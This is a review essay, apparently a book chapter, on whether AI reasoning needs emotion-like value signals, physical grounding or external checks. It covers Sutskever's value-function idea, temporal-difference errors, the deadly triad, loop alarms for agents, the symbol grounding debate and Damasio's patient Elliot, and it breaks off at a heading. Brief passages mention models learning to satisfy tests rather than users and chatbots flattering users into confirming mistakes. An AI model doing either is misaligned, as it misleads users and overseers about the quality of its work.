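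Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a related theory, in which emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts among a person's goals. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a chapter from a book about suffering, connects Simon's idea with the value functions of reinforcement learning. It treats how pleasant or unpleasant something is as a quick estimate of how good it would be to have it. A high estimate can interrupt other plans, as when a shopper notices chocolate. The chapter also suggests that an agent with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power might not need emotions, so the case for them depends on the limits of real reasoners.

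### Sutskever's value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar connection in *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), a podcast interview. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks, although he still did well on tests. Asked what the machine-learning equivalent of emotion would be, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing", though he didn't think any existing analogy was great. He suggested that emotions shape the human value function in some important way that evolution has hard-coded.

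A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until it receives a grade. The training then applies that grade to every step, including those that didn't help. A value function would let the model learn from a mistake much sooner.

Sutskever also thinks emotions are useful because they are fairly simple. Simple signals work tolerably well in many situations, including ones our ancestors never met. They can still mislead people, and his example is hunger, which is a poor guide where food is plentiful. He considers the human value function very robust overall, with a few exceptions around addiction.

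Sutskever qualifies the idea. When Patel asked whether pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, might already supply such a signal, Sutskever said that it could but that this wasn't obvious. The possibility isn't far-fetched, since text records many regrets, hunches and abandoned plans. He also said that a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that developers could achieve the same things without one, "just more slowly".

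The second qualification means his claim is about efficiency rather than necessity. He was talking about training, where slowness uses more computing power. For Simon's organism, which must meet some needs by a deadline, slowness can be fatal. An agent limited to 100 actions is in a similar position, so how badly an agent needs an early signal depends partly on how many actions it can take.

Sutskever describes a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He doesn't attribute this loop to missing emotions. He suggests that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or that developers may train too closely to the tests while the models generalise poorly. He regards poor generalisation as the more fundamental problem.

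### What one patient can show

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the inference from the man with the socks. His brain damage may have weakened his emotions without removing them. It may also have affected parts of the brain used for thinking, in which case his bad decisions need not have come from the loss of emotion. The post also disputes that emotions are simple, noting that most people would struggle to explain the difference between jealousy and envy.

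*Caring Machines*, an essay on the website Edge, draws a much stronger conclusion than Sutskever does from the case of Elliott, a patient of Antonio Damasio's. It states that "Making a decision requires emotion", because deciding requires wanting one outcome more than another. But a chess program ranks one move above another, and few people would say it has emotions. The program is therefore a counterexample unless ranking is enough to count as emotion, in which case the requirement is easy to meet.

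Even if an injury removed only a patient's emotions and their reasoning suffered, that would not show that an AI system needs something like emotion to reason. A human brain develops with emotion and may come to depend on it in ways that a different design would not.

### The temporal-difference error

Reinforcement learning gives the early judgment an exact form. Let *V*(*s*) be a learner's estimate, in state *s*, of the reward still to come. If a correct solution earns 1 at the end and a wrong one earns 0, this is simply the estimated chance of success. When a step leads from state *s* to state *s*′ and brings a reward *r*, the temporal-difference error is

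δ = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, as before. The error measures how much better or worse the prospects look after the step than they did before it.

Suppose a reasoner is working on a proof and puts its chance of success at 0.6. It then finds that its approach leads to a dead end, and the estimate falls to 0.2. There is no grade yet, so *r* = 0. With *γ* = 1,

δ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

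The negative error is available immediately, even if the grade is thousands of steps away. The reasoner can learn from it by lowering its estimate for the earlier state, from 0.6 to 0.4 with a learning rate of 0.5. It can also respond to a large negative error by stopping and going back to try something else, which requires no learning during the task.

The simplest learning rule changes only the estimate for the state just before the surprise. But in Sutskever's example, the model made its mistake a thousand steps earlier, when it chose its approach. The learner can apply the correction to that choice by comparing its present estimate directly with the one it made then. If the earlier estimate was also 0.6, the original choice receives the full −0.4.

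If the reasoner carries on anyway and fails, the final grade adds a second error of 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The two errors add up to −0.6, the difference between the final grade of 0 and the original estimate of 0.6. With *γ* = 1, the errors along a path always add up to the final grade minus the original estimate. The value function spreads this feedback over the path, so the learner gets part of it before the end. This fits Sutskever's remark that a learner could manage without a value function, but more slowly.

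The early part is only a forecast, though. If the approach was sound and the estimate of 0.2 was wrong, the −0.4 discourages a good idea. The estimate comes from the reasoner itself, so unlike a grade from a proof checker, it is not an independent check. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 researchers had found it hard to learn the value of a half-finished solution because there are so many possible paths. He added that a programmer may follow a wrong idea, go back and change something. Sutskever replied that it might be difficult but that deep learning could do it.

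### When value estimates run away

A learner bootstraps when it adjusts its estimates towards its own later estimates without waiting for the real outcome. This makes the early signal possible, but it also creates a feedback loop in which errors can grow.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a separate estimate of each action's value in each state. It uses the highest of these estimates as the state's value, on the assumption that the agent will choose the best action. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and chance errors independently make each estimate +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so Q-learning's average estimate of the state's value is 0.5. With ten such actions, the average is almost 1.

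The inflated value then feeds into the estimate for the previous step, where more noise inflates it again. If this happens at every step of a long chain, with two actions at each step and *γ* = 0.9, each state's excess is 0.5 plus 0.9 times the next state's excess. Far from the end of the chain, the excess approaches 5, although every state's true value is zero. An agent that acts on its estimates can discover the error when the overrated actions return less reward than it estimated, but an agent that learns only from old records can't.

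The usual remedy, double Q-learning, trains two sets of estimates on different experience. The learner uses one set to pick the best-looking action and the other to estimate its value. In the example, the second estimate is as likely to be −1 as +1 whichever action the learner picks, so the average returns to 0. Some methods instead take the lower of two estimates, which makes the learner cautious and can lead it to undervalue good options.

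A worse failure can occur when a learner combines three things:

- function approximation, in which states share adjustable numbers, as they do in a neural network;
- bootstrapping;
- off-policy learning, in which the learner studies one way of behaving from records of another.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the deadly triad. In a small example, state A leads to state B, B leads to the end, and neither step brings any reward. The learner has one adjustable number, *w*, and estimates the value of A as *w* and of B as 2*w*. Both states are actually worth 0, so the correct value of *w* is 0.

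Suppose *w* starts at 1, *γ* is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the records contain only the step from A to B. The first error is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so the learner raises *w* by 0.08 to bring A's value closer to B's. But this raises B's value by twice as much, so the next error is larger. Every pass multiplies *w* by 1.08, which makes this a runaway loop in the same sense as before, with a gain above 1. After 100 passes, *w* is about 2,200.

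Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. If A and B had separate numbers, raising one would not change the other. If the learner used the real outcome, which is 0, as its target, *w* would shrink by a tenth on each pass. If it learned from complete runs, it would also train on the step from B to the end, which would move B's value toward 0. That second correction multiplies *w* by 0.6, so a complete run multiplies it by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65.

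Engineers rarely want to give up any of the three, so they look for ways to keep the combination stable. Many train against a frozen copy of the estimates and refresh it only occasionally. This often steadies training in practice, but in the example the estimates still grow, only in jumps, because each new copy is larger than the last. Another approach is to use more steps of real reward before relying on an estimate. Some learning rules are also mathematically guaranteed to settle, at least in simple cases like this one. A cruder fix is to cap the estimated chance of success at 1, which keeps it from growing forever but may leave the reasoner permanently certain that a bad plan will work.

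### A design for an emotion-like controller

Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, requires more than a value estimate before calling a controller emotion-like. The main aim of this work is to find out whether such a controller could do without features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as representations of the system's own internal states. The example is an agent moving through a crowd, with one need for company and another for independence. At each step the agent goes through the following loop:

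1. It sorts the scene into a category, such as "moderately crowded".
2. It compares its needs with their targets. The gaps produce drives and a state resembling loneliness or feeling crowded.
3. It looks up similar episodes in memory. It receives only their emotional tone and a leaning towards some kind of behaviour, without any details of what happened.
4. It combines the needs and the memories into one emotional state and a set of preferences among broad policies, such as approaching or fleeing.
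5. It turns these preferences into a particular action, such as moving in a certain direction.
6. It judges how well the action met its needs, and stores the episode along with that judgment.

Arousal affects how decisively the agent chooses by changing a setting called the temperature. If approaching scores 0.4 higher than withdrawing, the formula Borotschnig uses gives approaching a 60% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.2. If arousal lowers the temperature, an agitated agent will stop wavering and act. This is one way for emotion to end deliberation, though the agent will be just as decisive when its memories are misleading.

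The memory could also prolong a mood. An unpleasant encounter makes the agent's state more negative the next time it meets a similar crowd, and the agent stores that state too. The judgment after each action counteracts this, but only if the agent still goes near crowds often enough to have a good experience. People with phobias have the same problem when they avoid what they fear.

Borotschnig calls the work a conceptual exploration. It gives a specification that someone could implement, but no evidence that the resulting agent would reason better.

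### Getting agents out of loops

Frustration often makes people give up on something that isn't working, so a repetitive loop is a good place to test whether an agent needs something similar. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a simple alarm on Jev, a fast decision model that scores the available actions without writing out its reasoning. Their program counts how often the agent has taken the same action in the same observed situation. When Jev proposes that action for the third time, the program blocks it and hands control to a language model for up to two actions before returning it to Jev.

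In one task, the agent had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When the alarm went off at step 27, the language model opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev then finished the task at step 34. On its own, Jev used all 100 of its allowed actions.

Yu and colleagues ran 134 household tasks, 100 navigation tasks and 100 cooking games, all in text. They also tried two versions of the alarm that never called a language model. In one, Jev took its next-best action that hadn't reached the limit. In the other, Jev chose again with the repeated actions removed. The last two rows of the table are averages over seven language models.

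| Set-up | Household tasks completed | Navigation tasks completed | Cooking games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Alarm, then next-best action | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Alarm, then Jev chooses again | 82.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Alarm, then help from a language model | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Blocking the repeated action accounted for roughly two-fifths to half of the improvement, depending on the task. The rest came from having a better reasoner choose what to do instead. *DeLoop* (2026) found a related problem in language-model agents, which kept looping even when they had summaries designed to preserve their past actions. It trains the agent on its own later recoveries, so that the agent learns which action eventually broke the loop.

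Compared with using a language model throughout, the alarm helped least in cooking, probably because some cooking steps can't be undone. The alarm is a counter that triggers only after repetition, and by then the agent may have already ruined an ingredient. A value estimate might have prevented or caused the mistake, depending on its accuracy.

The bottom row of the table weakens the claim that reasoning needs an added alarm, because the language models did very well without one. The alarm mostly saved time and money. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the helper, the average household task cost about 5 cents, compared with 46 cents when Astra made every decision, and the success rate was 100% either way. Such models may already have internal signals that serve the same purpose as the alarm. Anthropic researchers have found representations of emotion concepts in one of the company's models, though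 *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that their account captures only a fragment of what emotions do.

Agents can also escape loops without judging how well they are doing. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), common software for building agents lets developers set a maximum number of rounds, which is the simplest form of Simon's impatience. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tried to open a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox, and moderate noise in its observations was associated with fewer repetitive loops and more success. This is probably because a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so without noise the model keeps getting the same observation and has nothing to prompt a different attempt.

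Other researchers work with signals they explicitly call emotional. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) uses emotion signals from inside a model to select among its skills. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, alter emotion directly in a model's internal states and find that this changes how agents behave over several steps. Some emotions improved performance, but stronger emotions didn't always have larger effects. To show that the emotional content matters, an experimenter would need to compare a frustration signal with a plain repetition counter and with equally frequent but randomly timed interruptions.

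## The case that text and non-physical checks are enough

The repetition counter that got Jev out of its loops had no body and no estimate of how well things were going. If something so crude can help, a model trained on text may need neither physical feedback nor anything like emotion to keep its reasoning steady. The strong version of this view is that text alone is enough, because people's writing already reflects how the world has corrected them. The weaker version is that a text-trained model also needs independent checks, but that program tests, proof checkers and people's objections can provide them without sensors.

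In the strong version, training on a great deal of careful work might give a model habits, such as redoing a sum, that keep the loop gain *g* below 1. The weaker version allows *g* to stay above 1 but relies on an outside correction *k* to bring the total down.

Text contains the results of many corrections. A manual on bridge building, for example, reflects collapses that most of its readers never saw. But text also preserves mistakes and open disputes, such as the one over whether lost people walk in circles, which took an experiment to settle. Old text also contains no record of new mistakes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have learned from any book whether its order had arrived.

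Philosophers have argued about the limits of text for decades, but mostly about whether symbols can have meaning for a machine or whether a machine can think. Drawing a conclusion about stable reasoning from those debates requires a further argument, which people often leave out.

### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes the learner looks up leads only to more shapes. Someone who already reads Chinese can interpret the entries, but the entries' meaning is then "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", in Harnad's phrase, which *An Essay concerning machine understanding*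 (2024) quotes.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) describes the circularity precisely by treating a dictionary as a network of words that define other words. If "big" is defined as "large" and "large" as "big", a learner who knows neither word can't learn either from the dictionary, but one who has learned "large" by seeing large things can learn "big" from its definition. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad says that around 1,000 words would be enough to define all the rest if they were directly grounded, by which he means that the learner can recognise and handle the things they refer to.

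A language model's training text shows common words in an enormous number of contexts, while a dictionary gives each word only a short definition. How people use words also partly follows how things are related, so the easiest premise to attack is that a huge body of text is no better than a dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) with GPT-3, an early language model. Given some colour names paired with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 produced good codes for other colour names. Its training text apparently contained enough information about how colours are related that it needed only a few examples to match other names to codes.

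Harnad's defenders can reply that relations alone fit more than one world. A reasoner could have left and right swapped and everything else mirrored to match, including which side the heart is on and which way clock hands turn. Everything it read would still be consistent. In the terms of *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), its relational grounding would be intact, but its referential grounding, the link between words and things, would be wrong. Yet its written conclusions would match ours word for word, and the error would not grow as it reasoned and would show only when someone asked it to point left.

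Harnad's remedy was to connect symbols to the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links one kind of internal representation to another. Adding a camera gives a neural network more numbers but doesn't explain how any of them come to be about apples. Harnad answers that he means the ability to deal with actual apples, which a robot could have and a chatbot could not.

### The octopus and the coconut catapult

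The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that person's place.

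The octopus handles small talk well. Then the remaining correspondent invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never encountered coconuts or rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which has worked before. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to turn some sticks into a weapon, it can't give her any useful advice.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* between expressions and what people use them to communicate. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, then

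*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

That is, *M* is a collection of pairs, each consisting of an expression and an intent. They conclude that no amount of text will reveal this relation to a learner, because text contains the expressions but not the intents.

Their prediction that the octopus must eventually give itself away has held up less well than the definition. When they gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the bear problem, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that by 2023 models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus also learned only from what two people wrote to each other, whereas a language model's training text includes explanations of levers, knots and bears by people who have dealt with them.

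Bender and Koller anticipated the objection about quantity, arguing that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies because people constantly think of new things to say. But a learner that picks up general patterns can answer questions it has never seen, much as a child who has learned to add can do new sums.

Their stronger defence is that good performance wouldn't prove that meaning is present. For example, if a model that had studied two languages separately could translate as accurately as systems trained on matched sentences, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. With this defence they keep their claim about meaning but give up the prediction about performance. Stability is a matter of performance, so even if the defence is right, a text-trained system could reason as steadily as anyone.

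The argument is also compatible with the weaker view. Bender and Koller say that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do. But they concede that public code contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret them would have "partial grounding". On their account, program tests therefore supply some of the grounding that plain text lacks.

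### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) challenges the broader claim that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. If that were true, a language model without senses could not think. Chalmers responds with what he calls a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had senses, bodily feelings or mental images. The idea goes back to the floating man imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. This man comes into existence fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and Avicenna held that he would still affirm his own existence.

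Chalmers starts with a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The description contains no obvious contradiction, and Chalmers holds that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless something defeats the inference. He examines five possible defeaters, theories on which all thinking partly consists of:

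- sensory experience or representation;
- relations to the environment;
- the active use of tools outside the head;
- processes in the body;
- motor action.

He finds each of them plausible for some thoughts but not for all thoughts. For example, someone who has never seen colour may not fully grasp "red", but it is hard to see why the same should hold for "two".

The step from conceivable to possible is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who doesn't know chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible. Thinking might similarly have a hidden nature that involves sensing. Chalmers replies that a system without senses could then still do what he calls "schminking", which meets every ordinary requirement for thinking and lacks only the hidden ingredient. He regards schminking as about as good as thinking, and the difference would hardly matter to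 someone who wants a correct proof.

A pure thinker could reason about logic, mathematics and causes, and could speculate about the structure of an outside world with little evidence. It couldn't fully understand pain or know how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers then supposes that the thinker can also read and write. By reading about Barack Obama, it could think about Obama himself, because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him. It would still understand "red" only second-hand, through what others have written.

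Chalmers also doubts that senses would make a language model better at tasks posed in words. The text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4, a 2023 model, did about equally well on many standardised tests. He would expect no gap between powerful models with and without senses if the text-only model received the same information in words. This supports the view that text is enough for answering exam questions. A long task, in which each answer affects the next question, is a harder test of stability.

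A being with no inputs has no independent checks on its reasoning. If the pure thinker misremembers a theorem, it can go through the proof again, but a settled misconception will probably spoil the second attempt too. Chalmers's argument supports the possibility of thought without senses, but he doesn't claim that such thought would stay accurate. A thinker that can read has an advantage because someone can write to it and object to its reasoning.

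### How a text-trained model might refer to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the narrower question of whether a language model's internal states can be about anything outside language. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a representation's links to things in the world, to the senses and movement, to other words, to an understanding shared between speakers, and to a store of facts. They argue that only a link to the world can solve Harnad's problem, because the other four connect representations to other representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

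On this account, a state refers to something if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because carrying that information was useful. The second condition is meant to explain how a representation, unlike smoke, can be mistaken. Cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions for edges in a scene, so a cell that fires when no edge is present misrepresents the scene.

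In a follow-up post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model might qualify. People see dogs and write about them, so the text "bears the world's imprint", and a model's states can indirectly carry information about dogs. Post-training then rewards accurate answers, which preserves the states that help to produce them. They suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formally constrained domains. For instance, models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the board position.

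Coelho Mollo and Millière counter the octopus thought experiment with another. A brain implant, the sensorigraph, records everything that millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would richly link the word "football" to sights, sounds and kicking movements, but like a language model, it would have learned from records of other people's interactions with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the recordings would hold far more information than text, but conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. The example also matters for stability, because even a rich recording does not respond to the mistakes of the system that learns from it.

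Critics can ask Coelho Mollo and Millière who decides what counts as accurate. If human raters reward answers that merely sound right, training will preserve states that track the raters' approval. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting below the post, compares the model to a PID controller, a device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. He asks what the difference is, since people also tune the controller's states for successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents temperature in a very modest way, since they don't claim that language models understand or have minds either.

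*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. For reasoning, reference makes correction possible, because a state that refers to the stock on a shelf can be wrong about that stock. It doesn't ensure that anything will correct the error.

### What the defenders of experience say now

In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the computer scientist Casey Kennington (2026) defends the older position against current models. Kennington argues that "text is not language", since many languages have no writing and children speak or sign before they read. Children also learn their first words face to face, while they and an adult attend to the same thing. Kennington estimates that they do this with a few million words, far fewer than a language model uses.

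Kennington argues that an apple has meaning for us because we have seen, held and eaten apples. When he asked ChatGPT whether it had ever seen one, it answered that it had never seen anything. The answer was presumably true, but it's weak evidence about meaning, because a model could produce it by imitating what people write about computers.

Kennington accepts that models learn from text what objects are good for, such as that chairs are for sitting on. But he argues that they can learn this only if somebody has written it down, and that learning it doesn't settle whether a chair means anything to a system that never needs to rest. He makes a similar point about strongly emotional experiences, arguing that "cancer" is more than an abstract concept to someone who has had it or watched a relative suffer from it.

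Such experience may well help a doctor understand why a patient is frightened, but whether it would help the doctor calculate a dose or notice a wrong figure carried over from the previous page is less clear. So Kennington's case is strongest as an argument about human-like understanding.

One argument is that models borrow their grounding from the people who wrote the text, much as blind people learn a great deal about colour from those who can see. Harnad replies that blind people can understand what others tell them because they have already grounded enough words through their other senses, and that a system with no direct experience has nothing to build on.

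Research on children complicates the argument that AI systems need senses. Bender and Koller cite a finding that infants learning English could pick up Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Television has both pictures and sound, so the infants presumably needed interaction with another person. A child may need a body for that, but an AI system can also get replies in a typed conversation.

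### Why meaningless symbols can still be stable

*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) imagines a stand-off between philosophers who warn that AI will fail because nobody has solved the problem of meaning and engineers who reply that they "couldn't care less". The two sides may be discussing different claims. One is that ungrounded symbols have no meaning for the system that uses them, and the other is that reasoning with such symbols is unstable. The first does not entail the second. A proof checker, for example, reasons stably with symbols that have no meaning for it.

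A proof checker is a program that takes a proof written in a formal language and tests each line against fixed rules. One rule might permit the line *Q* whenever the proof already contains both *P* and "if *P* then *Q*". The program applies this rule by comparing the shapes of the symbols, so it works equally well whether *P* stands for "it is raining", a fact about primes, or nothing at all. Harnad makes the same point about computation in general, that a machine can carry out an algorithm without understanding the symbols.

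The checker has no sensors, has nothing at stake, and doesn't understand its symbols, yet it is extremely stable. It checks line 1,000 as strictly as line 1, and it rejects any line that breaks a rule before later lines can build on it.

A checker arguably doesn't reason, because it never has to come up with a step, but it can check the steps a language model comes up with. Suppose the model is writing a 100-step proof and gets each step wrong 2% of the time. The checker always passes correct steps, and whenever it rejects a step, the model tries again with the same 2% chance of error.

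| Share of wrong steps that the checker misses | Chance that all 100 accepted steps are right |
|---|---|
| All of them (no checker) | 13% |
| Half | 36% |
| One in ten | 82% |
| None | 100% |

These figures apply only if each attempt is independent of the last. A real model may keep making the same mistake and never finish, but a perfect checker still keeps the mistake out of the proof.

The people who designed the checker's rules knew what the symbols were for, so the checker's reliability depends on their understanding. This shows that grounding was needed somewhere in the checker's history, but not that it is needed during the reasoning itself.

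Meaning matters again when someone decides what to prove. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that there is no largest prime but formally states that there is no largest number. The checker will accept a valid proof of that statement, even though it isn't the result she wanted. Someone who knows what the symbols are supposed to mean has to catch the mistake.

Grounding also doesn't ensure that a reasoner uses corrections. Hill's lost hunter knew what a highway was and still ignored one. A critic who argues that a system reasons unstably because its words lack meaning would have to show that only a grounded system can receive and use corrections. The proof checker example refutes that for formal proofs, but the claim could still hold for subjects where nobody can write down the rules.

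### Where checks are easy to get, and where they aren't

Mathematics and programming suit the weaker view because much of what matters in them happens inside the computer. A proof's validity depends on its lines, and running a program is often the quickest way to find out what it does. These checks take so little time and computing power that they can be repeated thousands of times, and how well an answer is written doesn't affect the result. The examples that most favour this view in the philosophical dispute also come from arithmetic, board games and code.

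A check covers only what somebody thought to check. A program meant to sort any list of numbers can pass its tests and still fail on an empty list if none of the tests includes one. If a model learns to satisfy the tests rather than the user, feedback from the tests steers it toward the wrong goal.

Errors are much harder to correct when their consequences are slow to appear. In a loop with a gain of 1.2, a check on every pass has to remove a sixth of the deviation to stop it from growing. If the check comes only on every tenth pass, the deviation grows to 6.2 times its original size, and the check has to remove 84% of it. Someone planning a pension system may wait decades for a clear result, by which time many other decisions rest on the original one. So much else will have changed that the planner may not be able to tell from the result which assumption was wrong.

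In social matters, the check is usually another person, and people can be persuaded. A friend can point out that an apology sounds insincere, but may also approve of a bad plan because the argument for it is charming or because disagreeing would be awkward. A chatbot and its user can end up confirming each other's mistakes, as Heylighen's worry about flattery suggests. People also can't rerun a difficult conversation to see whether different words would have gone better, as a programmer can rerun a failed test.

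Non-physical checks have a different limit when the question is about physical things. An engineer can simulate a shelf under load, but the simulation contains only what its developers knew or assumed about the wood, the screws and the wall. To find out whether the plaster is crumbling, someone has to look at it or hang something on it. The model doesn't have to do this itself. If a carpenter types "the screw came straight out", a text-only model has the result of a physical test. For problems of this kind, the weaker view still requires a person or an instrument to examine the wall, even though the model needs no body.

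## What patients and experiments show about emotion in human reasoning

The bodily view and the value-signal view both start from evidence about people. The best-known case is a man who kept his intelligence after brain surgery but could no longer manage his life. How strongly his case supports either view depends on whether his loss of emotion caused his poor decisions.

### Elliot

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot. Elliot was in his thirties, a husband, father and respected employee of a business firm, when doctors found a benign tumour the size of a small orange pressing on his frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed the tumour and the tissue it had damaged. The loss centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. On the right side, it also included the white matter, the nerve fibres beneath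 the cortex.

Back at work, Elliot could do each part of a job and still not finish it. When he had a client's documents to sort, he might spend the whole day carefully reading one of them, or an afternoon deciding whether to sort by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him, as did later employers. Against his friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a scheme with a disreputable partner and lost it all. He also divorced twice.

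His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory and attention were normal. He easily passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which people with frontal damage often fail. In this test, the person has to notice when the examiner changes the sorting rule. He could also list ways out of an awkward social situation, predict how others would react and reason well about moral dilemmas. At the end of one session, after suggesting plenty of workable options, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

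Damasio admits that he paid little attention to Elliot's emotions at first, because Elliot was calm and pleasant. Over many hours of conversation, he noticed that Elliot described the ruin of his life without distress, and that he seemed to suffer more from hearing the story than Elliot did from telling it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. By the time of the book, Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with similar damage and had found that all of them had both flat emotion and poor decision-making.

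Retellings have changed Elliot's story. Sutskever recalled a man who took hours to choose his socks. That sounds like Elliot, but Damasio's chapter on Elliot doesn't mention socks. A closer match is another patient, whom Damasio doesn't name, who spent most of half an hour weighing two possible dates for his next appointment, down to the likely weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and put his diary away. Elliot also hadn't lost all emotion. He was quietly funny, and on the rare occasions when he got angry, it passed at once.

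Even the clinical accounts differ. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, summarise a 1985 report on E.V.R., an accountant whose tumour, lost savings and divorces match those of Elliot, a patient in Damasio's book. They write that E.V.R. quit his first job to go into business with a former colleague whom the firm had fired, whereas Damasio writes that the firm dismissed Elliot.

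Accounts of an older case disagree more seriously. Damasio describes a patient of Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield whose frontal lobes were crushed in an accident at sixteen, and groups him with people who could not organise their future or hold a job. Loring and Meador describe the same patient, K.M., who had been violent and stubborn since the accident. After Penfield removed about a third of both frontal lobes to treat his epilepsy, K.M. became considerate, joined the army and had no trouble finding work, though a wartime labour shortage may have helped. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, perhaps partly because the second test was a different version. Hebb and Penfield concluded that abnormal brain tissue can do more harm than missing tissue. Similarly, a corrector that pulls towards the wrong place can be worse than no corrector.

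Elliot had grown up with normal emotions and still had the social knowledge that they may have helped him acquire. If emotion mattered only during learning, he should have been able to manage with what he had already learned. Damasio also cites a man who suffered frontal damage around the time of birth and never developed normal social behaviour. People seem to need whatever the region contributes both to learn how to live with others and to apply what they have learned.

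### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, sets out the explanation he drew from such patients. "Somatic" means bodily, and the process runs as follows:

1. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores links between kinds of situation and the bodily states that went with them in the person's past.
2. When a similar situation comes up, the person recalls facts about it. At about the same time, the stored link brings back the bodily state, or the brain's pattern for that state.
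3. The state marks an imagined outcome as good or bad. The person may feel this as an alarm or an attraction, or it may tilt the choice without reaching awareness.
4. The marks quickly eliminate some options and favour others, which leaves fewer for deliberate reasoning to compare.

Without the marks, every option looks about equally good, and the person has to work through them all by logic. A plan with five successive either-or choices, for example, can go 32 ways, but only four remain if marks immediately rule out one side of three of those choices. Damasio adds that the marks boost attention and working memory, the ability to hold information while using it, so the person can keep a distant consequence in mind long enough to think about it.

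Step 2 can happen in two ways. In the "body loop", the heart, gut, skin and muscles change, and the brain senses the change. In the "as if body loop", the brain produces the matching pattern without involving the body. Damasio thinks the body loop came first but that adults may now use the as-if loop more often. The hypothesis therefore depends less on the body than its name suggests. It is also harder to test, because a person who gets little feedback from the body could still be using the as-if loop.

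Damasio also limits the claim mainly to personal and social decisions under uncertainty, where past experience matters and nobody can calculate the outcome. He conjectures that the same mechanism helps people with impersonal problems, such as designing a house whose basement won't flood. He also says that people still need logic after the markers have acted. The Edge essay's claim that making a decision requires emotion is much stronger, and the main experiment doesn't test it.

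### A game with four decks

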